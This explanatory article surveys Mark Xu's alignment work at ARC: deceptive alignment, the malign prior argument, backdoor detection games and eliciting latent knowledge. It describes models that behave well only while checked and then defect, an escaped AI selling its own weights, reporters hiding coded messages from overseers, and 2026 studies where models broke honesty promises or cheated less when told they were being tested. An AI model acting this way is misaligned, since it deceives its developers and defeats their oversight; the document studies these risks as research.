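# Mark Xu on Deceptive Alignment, Eliciting Latent Knowledge and Heuristic Arguments

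## Mark Xu's career and the problem he works on

Mark Xu researches AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. He became known for posts on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2020 and 2021, and then did theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Most of his work addresses the difficulty of trusting a system that behaves well whenever anyone checks it.

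Suppose a bank trains a model to approve or refuse payments. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the model's error on a set of examples. The range of inputs these examples come from is called the training distribution. After training, the model correctly handles a million new payments from the same range, and the bank wants to put it in charge of every account. Nobody has tested the model in that role, because a real test would require handing over the accounts, and a staged one might differ from the real situation in ways the model can detect. The million correct results don't show how the model would behave in that role, because many different networks would give the same answers on ordinary payments but could behave differently elsewhere.

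Testing is not enough even for ordinary inputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of two weeks at ARC, illustrates this with an example. Suppose testing shows that a random input leads to a harmful act at most once in a million times. If people send the system a billion requests a day, that still allows a thousand harmful acts a day. To get the figure down to one in 10<sup>30</sup> by testing, the developer would need more samples than anyone could ever run, and would have to both run the model and judge whether its action was harmful for each one. The physicist also describes estimating the risk from the model's internal workings. If a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each rarer than one in 10<sup>10</sup> and each independent of the others, then it is rarer than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent,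 and a single common cause behind them would invalidate it.

### Career

Xu did his early research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit in the same field, where the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored him. On his blog, Xu describes a post about the inner workings of goal-directed systems as part of that research. Other posts from these years are about the odd behaviour of learning rules that favour short programs, and about models that behave well in training for reasons of their own. He also wrote two series, *Training Regime* and *Intermittent Distillations*. The second was a digest of other people's research, which he called a low-budget version of an existing alignment newsletter.

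Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. When ARC first advertised for researchers that December, Christiano and Xu were its only research staff. They hoped to add one or two people early in 2022 and would consider applicants with no research background if they liked inventing algorithms and finding counterexamples to them. ARC published the call on the same day as its first technical report, which was about getting a model to report what it knows. Xu's list of posts includes a second call, for theoretical researchers, in June 2023, and ends in September 2024 with work on backdoors and on estimating very rare failures in neural networks.

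His current position is less clear. In September 2025, Xu's Alignment Forum profile still read "I do alignment research at the Alignment Research Center." ARC's team page listed him as an external collaborator in May 2026. By September 2026, the page listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano but not Xu, with no explanation.

### The worst-case standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds ideas to an unusually harsh standard. It is unsatisfied with an algorithm, meaning here a procedure for training or checking a model, if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down", even if nobody has shown that the story is likely or that any existing network behaves that way.

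The 2021 hiring call listed three requirements for a method. It must be competitive, meaning that developers who use it don't end up with much weaker systems than those who don't. It must keep working however far developers scale up machine learning. And it must work in any situation the researchers can plausibly imagine, without assumptions about what networks learn internally. Most rejected methods fail the last requirement, which rules out the defense that "real models probably don't do that".

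Such a rule is useful partly because it saves work. A theorist can discard an idea by describing a single situation in which it fails, without writing code or training a model, and ARC reported that it could almost always rule out its own ideas this way. The better reason is that ARC expects modern training techniques to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. If that is right, the networks that matter are unlike the ones available for testing today, and, as in the bank's problem, a method that works on the tested cases may fail on the others. Reasoning about every plausible network is one way to avoid extrapolating from today's networks to those.

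ARC acknowledges that a researcher who works this way may completely miss methods that exploit some structure real networks have and imaginary ones lack. Xu uses a familiar example from computer science. People often solve instances of NP-hard problems very quickly, though no known method is fast on all of them. Someone who insisted on the worst case would have rejected those useful methods.

ARC and MIRI disagreed about whether anything can meet the standard. In 2021 ARC put the odds at perhaps 50-50, and thought that most MIRI researchers considered the goal out of reach without some philosophical breakthrough. ARC was hopeful because several approaches looked open, nobody had clearly described an obstacle that would defeat them all, and hardly anyone had tried. These are good reasons to try but weak reasons to expect success, and ARC acknowledged this when it attributed the disagreement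 mostly to differing intuitions. Its main argument was that a search with a reasonable chance of success is worth making, and that a failed one should at least teach the searchers why it failed.

In a later forum post, Xu urged alignment researchers to consider moving to AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of models safely even if they are misaligned. He guessed that a typical alignment researcher reading the post had about a 45% chance of doing more good there. At the time, he was spending most of his own working hours on ARC's agenda, hoping to solve what he called "the entire problem".

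### How the theory gets done

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), which he says came mostly out of long conversations with Christiano, Xu tries to demystify this work. He thinks theory is much more like experiment than like the popular picture of a theorist sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives. The theorist explores data, in the form of thought experiments, toy cases and small computations, then forms a hunch, states it as a hypothesis and tries to disprove it. He grants that theorists get worse feedback than experimenters do.

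He divides the work into four modes:

1. Decide what ought to happen in real situations.
2. Decide what ought to happen in cases simple enough to work through by hand.
3. State a general algorithm that gives the right result in the simple cases.
4. Look for a case where the algorithm gives the wrong one.

In practice, researchers work in all four modes at once, with shifting emphasis. A day or two in one mode is normal, and Xu would start to worry after about three days. Over days and weeks, a researcher should be able to point to particular algorithms or examples as units of progress, since a feeling of understanding more doesn't count.

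A toy case from the post shows what a counterexample on paper looks like. Two cameras watch a diamond. Let *d* be true when the diamond is there, and let *h<sub>x</sub>* and *h<sub>y</sub>* be true when someone has hacked the first or the second camera. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if somebody has hacked that camera:

*x* = *d* OR *h<sub>x</sub>*  
*y* = *d* OR *h<sub>y</sub>*

The researcher wants a method that can examine this small circuit and pick out the part that stands for the diamond. The right answer is *d*. The tempting wrong answer is "*x* AND *y*", meaning both cameras show a diamond, which is also true when a thief has hacked both. Suppose a single hack, *h*, fools both cameras, so that *x* and *y* each equal *d* OR *h*. Swapping *d* and *h* leaves both formulas unchanged, which shows, without any experiment, that no method using only these formulas can tell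 a diamond from a hack. Xu uses this impossibility result to decide where to look next, by going back to the real situation and asking what it contains that the toy version leaves out.

His most repeated advice is to be specific. He considers "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" a poor example, and prefers strings of a thousand bits, drawn from a stated distribution, where a string counts as a dog if its first fifty bits are all 1. Precision makes ideas easier to refute. Nobody can refute the claim that a sorting method is "fast enough", but a list of four numbers might disprove the claim that it always needs fewer than 2*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* comparisons.

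The weak point of the worst-case standard is that it relies on judging which failure stories are "plausible". Failure can be calculated in a fully specified toy case but not in a real network, and Xu concedes that rejecting an algorithm because of a plausible story takes a lot of judgment. Two careful people could apply the standard to the same idea and disagree.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares ARC in late 2025 to a university computer science lab, with regular meetings, papers and talks, and colleagues arguing at a whiteboard over a combinatorics problem.

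### Evidence and risk in the short posts

Xu likes to use examples because he thinks the first sample gives the most information, an argument he credits to Ben Pace of LessWrong. Someone who has no idea what a "wazlot" is can't guess its weight. Once they learn that one wazlot weighed 142 grams, they know the rough scale of all the others, because things that sometimes weigh 142 grams don't usually also weigh as much as a star. They would learn far less from a second wazlot.

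*Strong Evidence is Common*, one of his best-known posts, applies the same kind of reasoning to belief in general. Xu tells a stranger his name, and the stranger believes him. How much evidence was that? Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says that the odds after hearing something equal the odds before multiplied by a ratio: how much more probable the remark is if the claim is true than if it is false. Xu puts the odds that a random person is called Mark Xu at a generous 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards the stranger would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says so. Hence

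ratio = (20 / 1) ÷ (1 / 1,000,000) = 20,000,000.

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the two words provided log<sub>2</sub> 20,000,000 bits, or a little over 24. Yet people who work through Bayes' rule deliberately tend to use moderate numbers. Xu admitted in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule* that he usually put the strength of evidence between 1:100 and 100:1. He thought this might be excusable, because someone confused enough to do the calculation explicitly probably doesn't have strong evidence.

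Xu's next example is less convincing. He says that if only the top 1% of traders make money, someone needs evidence of just 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being one of them. The arithmetic works (99 to 1 would be enough), but evidence that strong is harder to get for trading skill than for a person's name, because people rarely give strangers a false name, while many bad traders have a lucky year.

By the same rule, the bank's million passes can't distinguish a model that means well from one that behaves well only where people can check. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, or zero bits of evidence, and another million passes would add nothing.

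*Defusing AGI Danger*, which Xu wrote under Hubinger's mentorship, compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a bomb and proposes laying out the full story of how it hurts people, then breaking whichever step is easiest to break. Xu tried this on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo and judged that the weakest steps were the claims that AI systems will pursue large, long-term goals and that those goals will be the wrong ones. He also saw a flaw in the method, which is that removing one story gives little reassurance to anyone who expects disaster by default, much like learning that the first ten lines of a thousand-line program contain no bug. ARC's standard is much stricter because it requires that no plausible story of failure remain.

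In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) considered a model that escapes from the company that spent a trillion dollars training it. The company seems to have overwhelmingly more resources, but the model has its own weights, and a competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for them, though the paper's stated assumptions give an upper figure of $750 billion. In the comments, Pace objected that two sellers can undercut each other until most of the profit is gone, and Xu replied that he was unsure how this would play out. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, criticized the framing because a clever enough system could steal or sabotage resources, so comparing starting resources settles little.

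In May 2021, Xu posted *Less Realistic Tales of Doom*, a set of fables about different ways catastrophe could happen, including a broken arms treaty and a conquering state whose AI does exactly what it is told. In one fable, humanity never stops monitoring its AI systems, catches the occasional attempt at treachery, and gives the systems a little more power each time things go well. This works for a billion years, and then the systems turn on everyone.

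## Why a learner might behave well only until it matters

The AI systems in Xu's billion-year fable wait for the right moment to act. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Xu had already described a more unusual learner that might do the same. The Solomonoff prior is a rule that gives every computable sequence a probability, with shorter programs counting for more. No real computer can run it, because it considers every possible program, but theorists study it as an idealised form of learning from data. Xu elaborates an argument by Christiano that anyone who relied on this rule for important decisions might be letting strangers make them. He credits most of the content to others and says he fleshed out the steps and built examples.

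### The malign prior argument

Take all the programs that run without input and print a string. A program *p* that is |*p*| bits long gets weight 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, and the probability of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs that print it:

P(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, summed over every program *p* that prints *x*.

One can predict what follows 0101 by comparing P(01010) with P(01011). Programs that contradict the data are ruled out, and each extra bit of length halves the weight of a program that remains.

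The rule penalises long programs but not slow ones, so it can favour enormous computations. Suppose we want to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate our whole universe from the beginning and then pick out that person's keystrokes. This program might be shorter than one that simulates only the room, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions than a room. But picking out the keystrokes takes many bits, and a program may need fewer bits if it instead simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads the answer from them.

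Simple laws can produce rich behaviour, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Xu expects some simple universes to evolve beings with goals, who gradually gain control of their surroundings. If these beings discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that some short program simulates their universe and prints whatever happens at an easily specified spot. By controlling that spot, they control the output of one of the programs in the prior. They print our data correctly so that their program isn't ruled out, until we use the prior for a decision they care about. Then they print the answer that suits them. A single wrong bit eliminates their program, but we may have already acted on their answer.

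Some invented bit counts show how their program could outweigh the honest one.

| What the program must specify | Honest program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits | 40 bits |
| Which of the agents' targets we are | none | 180 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 670 bits |

The agents' program is 30 bits shorter, so it has 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, times the weight. Past data can't correct this, because both programs predict the past perfectly. The agents save bits because they only simulate data that feeds decisions worth influencing, whereas the honest program has to locate our data among everything in the universe. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the agents can concentrate on universes whose version of the prior uses a language that favours them. Xu guesses that between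 one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these would save the agents roughly 30 to 40 bits.

The result is sensitive to how many bits the agents' laws take. If they took 500 bits instead of 450, the honest program would win by a factor of about a million. Xu estimates that a universe with agents in it might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. He bases this partly on very short programs for the Game of Life and on a guess that an 8-by-8 starting pattern could lead to intelligent life, though nobody knows whether one can.

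Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one which never switches, because nobody has to write the switch into the program. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe work out for themselves the plan to behave well and then defect.

Xu thought the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. A reviewer on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that the same danger applies to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations probably exist. Such an AI would ask why it is in such an influential position, and might conclude that someone is simulating that position to influence it. A commenter replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument.

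Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument depends little on the Solomonoff machinery. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether, in ten years, humanity's president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. Ordinary calculation favours war. But if the oracle concludes that it is probably inside a simulation, its honest prediction depends on what the simulators will do next, and anyone able to run many simulations gains influence over the answer. This version is easier to follow, and it depends on how seriously a good reasoner should take the idea that it is being simulated.

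In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) writes that he used to think the answer was obvious. He reasoned that if ideal reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be in a simulation, we should believe it, and nobody has attacked us. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot on an inhabited planet rather than from the inside of a star. The simulation hypothesis makes such data less surprising, because simulators would only care about decision-makers, and this advantage may be undeserved.

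Wyeth still has many doubts. The other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing universes they can never visit. The hypothesis also becomes less likely as important moments pass without interference. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all. That seems fair, since the argument has no obvious logical flaw but depends on many conditions. Xu cared about it because Christiano had applied roughly the same reasoning to the implicit preferences of neural networks.

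### Whether gradient descent leads to deception

Training might produce a neural network with goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term deceptive alignment in 2019 for a model that behaves as its trainers want during training because it expects this to serve its own goals later. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020), Xu compares such a model to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating sweets. The school punishes students for eating them, so the student feigns good manners to graduate sooner.

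On Xu's account, a model behaves this way if it meets four conditions:

- It pursues a goal that differs from the one its training rewards.
- It understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the current training episode.
- It expects good behaviour now to protect its goal better than open pursuit would.

His first argument that training would produce such models is that they outnumber the other models that could score perfectly. He describes three kinds of perfect scorer using an analogy from the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. Jesus wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it carefully. Blaise Pascal obeys because he hopes to get to heaven. Only one goal produces a model like Jesus, and few produce one like Luther, but almost any long-term goal could produce one like Pascal. A model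 picked at random from the perfect scorers would therefore probably be deceptive.

Xu also examines the path that training takes, because gradient descent doesn't pick models at random. Suppose the model's goal already agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases. Only the remaining 1% of examples can improve the goal, so progress on it becomes very slow. Meanwhile, almost every example rewards a better understanding of the world, including the training process. A model trained to predict text, for instance, will encounter text about gradient descent. Xu therefore expects the model to understand training before its goal is right. It can then score well without any further change to its goal.

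Trainers could try to correct the model's goal faster. If a model that should pick apples has learned to take round red things off trees, they can show it red ornaments and light bulbs. Xu replies that a deceptive model would pass these tests too. A commenter on the post objected that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. A model meets such examples early, before it has long-term goals or knows it is in training, and they may correct its goal before deception is possible. The objection is a good one because Xu's argument depends on the order in which these things develop, and his post gives no measurements of that order. Xu also concedes that if gradient descent favours simple models, it slightly favours the Luthers, which need only a pointer to the intended goal, not a separate goal of their own. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance of deceptive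 alignment in transformative AI below 1%.

Xu's *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* (2021) gives a reason why understanding might come first. Developers usually train a model on a vast general task, such as predicting internet text, and then fine-tune it on the task they want. If they fine-tune for human approval, the model already knows a great deal about what humans approve of and can use that knowledge to score well without adopting approval as a goal. Xu concludes that, for a given level of capability, this two-stage method makes deception more likely, though he allows that pretraining might still help alignment overall. The argument assumes that the pretrained model already pursues some objective. One commenter thought this false of language models, which he described as bundles of heuristics that match patterns in human text.

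### What models did in 2026

In 2020 nobody could check these conditions against a model that plainly understood its own training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's behaviour and training strengthens whatever scores well. The training aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The researchers then trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

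A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version held beliefs about its grader and acted on them against its developers' wishes, which is strong evidence for Xu's second condition. It is weak evidence for the third, because the researchers' measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from one that wants them as a means to something later.

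*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) bears on the third condition. In transcripts from routine tests, the researchers noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. The researchers' best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. A deceptive model would need this kind of reasoning. But GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so the transcripts don't show a model with a goal that conflicts with theirs.

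*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and openly tentative experiment on Anthropic's model Fable 5.2. When peralice added a line to a coding prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The bank in the earlier example has to worry about behaviour that improves under observation, although such behaviour doesn't require a long-term plan.

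If deception arises because a model cares about the future, one remedy is to build a myopic model, which cares only about the current episode. Such a model would gain nothing by behaving well now in exchange for freedom later. Xu was cautiously optimistic about this in 2020, and he and Hubinger later wrote *Open Problems with Myopia*. However, "care about apples" is a simpler goal than "care about apples in this episode but not in others", so training may favour the goal that extends to future episodes. Another possible remedy is to limit a model's computation, since a deceptive model uses some of it to check whether to defect yet. But a model could cut the computation spent on that check by a factor of a hundred by running it only once every hundred episodes.

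### The backdoor game

If none of this prevents a deceptive model from emerging, could a defender still catch it at the moment it starts to misbehave? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, including Xu, study a precise version of this question in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They use backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave only on rare trigger inputs. Other researchers had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model alone, so ARC's version also gives the defender the input that the model is about to process.

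The game uses a class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1 to every input, and a small number ε. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a range of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that range.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
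4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function and knows how it answers on random inputs. A defender who guesses wins half the time. Doing better is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, no defender could beat guessing in general, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

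For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of points on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*" have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer on a single point, but on two points they can never answer 1 for the smaller number and 0 for the larger. More flexible classes take more examples to learn. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

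Writing *d* for the VC dimension, the researchers proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence becomes nearly certain exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The winning strategy is to train a fresh function on a modest number of examples labelled by the suspect one, repeat this many times, and take a majority vote on the given input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender raises the alarm.

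Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each fresh function can then be trained on about 200,000 examples with at least a four-in-five chance that the attacker altered none of them. By the bounds in the proof, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

That strategy can take exponential time, so the researchers also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They found that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class from random examples, a defender can efficiently defend it by the same method of retraining and voting. They also showed that the reverse does not hold in general, by constructing a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn in a setting where programs can consult a shared random function. They conjectured that such a class also exists for ordinary programs, but they had no natural example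 and called finding one a central challenge.

No efficient defence works for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that two standard cryptographic tools exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave the same. Under those assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, and no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than a coin toss at detecting the change.

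Decision trees give a more hopeful result. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose every input is equally likely and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability 2<sup>−30</sup>, so it reaches any leaf that deep less than once in a million times. Let ε be 2<sup>−60</sup>. The original and backdoored trees give different answers on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. Such inputs must be extremely rare, so the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60. The original tree's leaf is almost certainly shallow, so the backdoored tree's leaf must be deep. The defender can therefore reject the given input if it reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

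This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no retraining. The researchers call it mechanistic because it is based on how the function computed its answer. They had few other examples of mechanistic defences. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives only ordinary-looking inputs, which is an obstacle to one obvious extension of the defence.

### How far the analogy goes

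ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a model that is aligned everywhere, the backdoored function to a deceptive model, and the trigger to an input that reveals the model has left training. The analogy fits well in one respect, since the two models behave alike on nearly all training inputs and very differently on a few others. Developers can also check inputs as they arrive, as the defender does against a backdoor. ARC has a reason to expect ε, the fraction of training inputs on which the two models differ, to be small, because training would remove frequent misbehaviour.

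The analogy fails because its trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. The retraining defence relies on that randomness. Also, if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training fresh copies may produce more of them, and a majority of deceptive models could vote for the wrong answer. ARC concludes that this defence probably exploits the flaw in the analogy. ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences, because a model must use some internal process to check whether it is still in training, and a defender might detect that process as it runs. ARC pursues this idea in its research on detecting a model by its mechanism.

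The negative result for circuits also transfers imperfectly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled program, but researchers understand little about what happens inside trained networks, so a less formal kind of scrambling is plausible. Developers can watch the whole training process, an advantage the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. ARC suggests new versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, as a developer might keep a record of training.

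## Getting a model to report what it knows

If developers could trust a model's answers about what it knows, they could find out whether a plan was safe before carrying it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, is about training a model to answer honestly when nobody can check. The problem is named after the report and usually shortened to ELK. Christiano had earlier described a related aim, universality, in which an overseer understands every belief one could reasonably attribute to the computation it watches.

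*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owners to operate. The system considers many sequences of actions, and a trained predictor generates the video the camera would record after each one. The owners can't follow the actions, but they can judge the predicted videos, and the system picks a sequence whose video they would like. However, the video may show a diamond because the machinery stopped a thief or because someone put a picture in front of the lens. If the picture is good enough, the owners will approve both plans.

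More cameras would help for a while, but the researchers didn't want to rely on them because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They looked instead to the predictor, which must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict what the camera shows afterwards.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Humans train the reporter on cases they understand. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. They hope that a reporter that answers honestly in these cases will also answer honestly in harder ones.

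To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, but their variables differ. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the humans have a single variable for where the diamond is: in the vault, in a robber's bag, or out of the country.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and converts the result into the human variable. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

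| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can humans label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and perfectly fakes the video | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the training examples can't include. They therefore get the same training score, and the data don't favor the honest one. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces human mistakes, while the direct translator is penalized for correct answers that contradict the labels.

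Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but some predictor might sometimes reason this way, and under ARC's worst-case standard that possibility is enough to reject the method. The researchers considered only clear failures, however, in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. This let them work on questions such as whether a diamond is in a room without first settling what knowledge or honesty is.

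### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a better method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the training still produces a human simulator.

The builder might ask one person to run the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a human could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9. The observer checks whether flaws 12, 17 or 90 were used, finds no sign of it, and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would score as well as the honest one and fail only later, when the AI finds an attack based on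 physics that no human knows. Other AI systems could teach the humans more physics, but gradient descent might still acquire such knowledge more efficiently than any process that has to explain it to people.

Another approach is to make training favour simple reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. But that mapping may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator may be simpler. For example, counting the people in a room is fairly easy for a translator if the predictor represents solid objects, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields.

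A subtler method uses the order of the predictor's computation, in which the video comes last. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the video shows the theft. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads from the predictor.

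The breaker answers with a careful robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has computed that the humans will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" at this point finishes sooner than an honest one and gets a smaller penalty. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training may reinforce it.

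The builder did better with a penalty on the reporter's computing time. A direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while a human simulator has to make its own inferences in human terms. If the training questions are hard enough, answering honestly might take less computation than simulating a human. The researchers could neither show nor rule out that such questions exist.

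No strategy in the report met the standard. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and the researchers thought even their first method could plausibly produce an honest reporter.

### The prize

ARC then invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy, with a deadline of 15 February. An entry could win by overcoming every counterexample ARC had listed, even if ARC then thought of a new one. *Consider trying the ELK contest* described the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find people to hire.

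In an early round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 2022). The full contest drew 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. None solved the problem. ARC was surprised by how good the entries were and by how many repeated ideas it had already considered.

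The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest account of the world should help with this. But a reporter could also pass on information in code, through its choice of words or made-up answers to questions the humans can't judge. Some entrants proposed restricting the wording and checking the answers for consistency. ARC replied that a reporter might still be able to hide a message, for example by inventing events on the dark side of the moon, which nothing in the vault would contradict. Trainers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, many relevant questions can't be settled from the video either, including whether anyone tampered.

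Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters that change their answers abruptly. For example, a robber might hide his theft by raising a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond. Raising it takes him one second on his first attempt, and each attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, he raises it in about two milliseconds, between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about them, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

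The difficulty is defining a small change. If trainers measure change inside the predictor, a small change there may correspond to a large one in the world. For example, if a predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" would be a tiny edit that reversed a fact, and an honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly.

Some of the other winners proposed limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read. ARC answered with a version of the careful robber, since a reporter sometimes needs less information to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. Others proposed compressing the state until it no longer revealed what a human would see. ARC objected that the most efficient compression might keep only what matters to a human and discard what a direct translator needs. This is one of ARC's weaker counterexamples, because it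 wasn't sure that any computer could carry out such a compression.

### Checking the reason behind a prediction

Over the following year, ARC shifted almost entirely to an idea from its original report, examining why a model's predictions fit together. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) describes this approach, which ARC developed jointly with Xu. Developers would find the normal reason diamonds appear in the predicted videos, then check whether they appear in each new prediction for the same reason.

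Normally a diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off atoms that have stayed in place. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames, the video doesn't change, but this explanation no longer applies. Developers could notice that the explanation had failed without having thought of replicas in advance.

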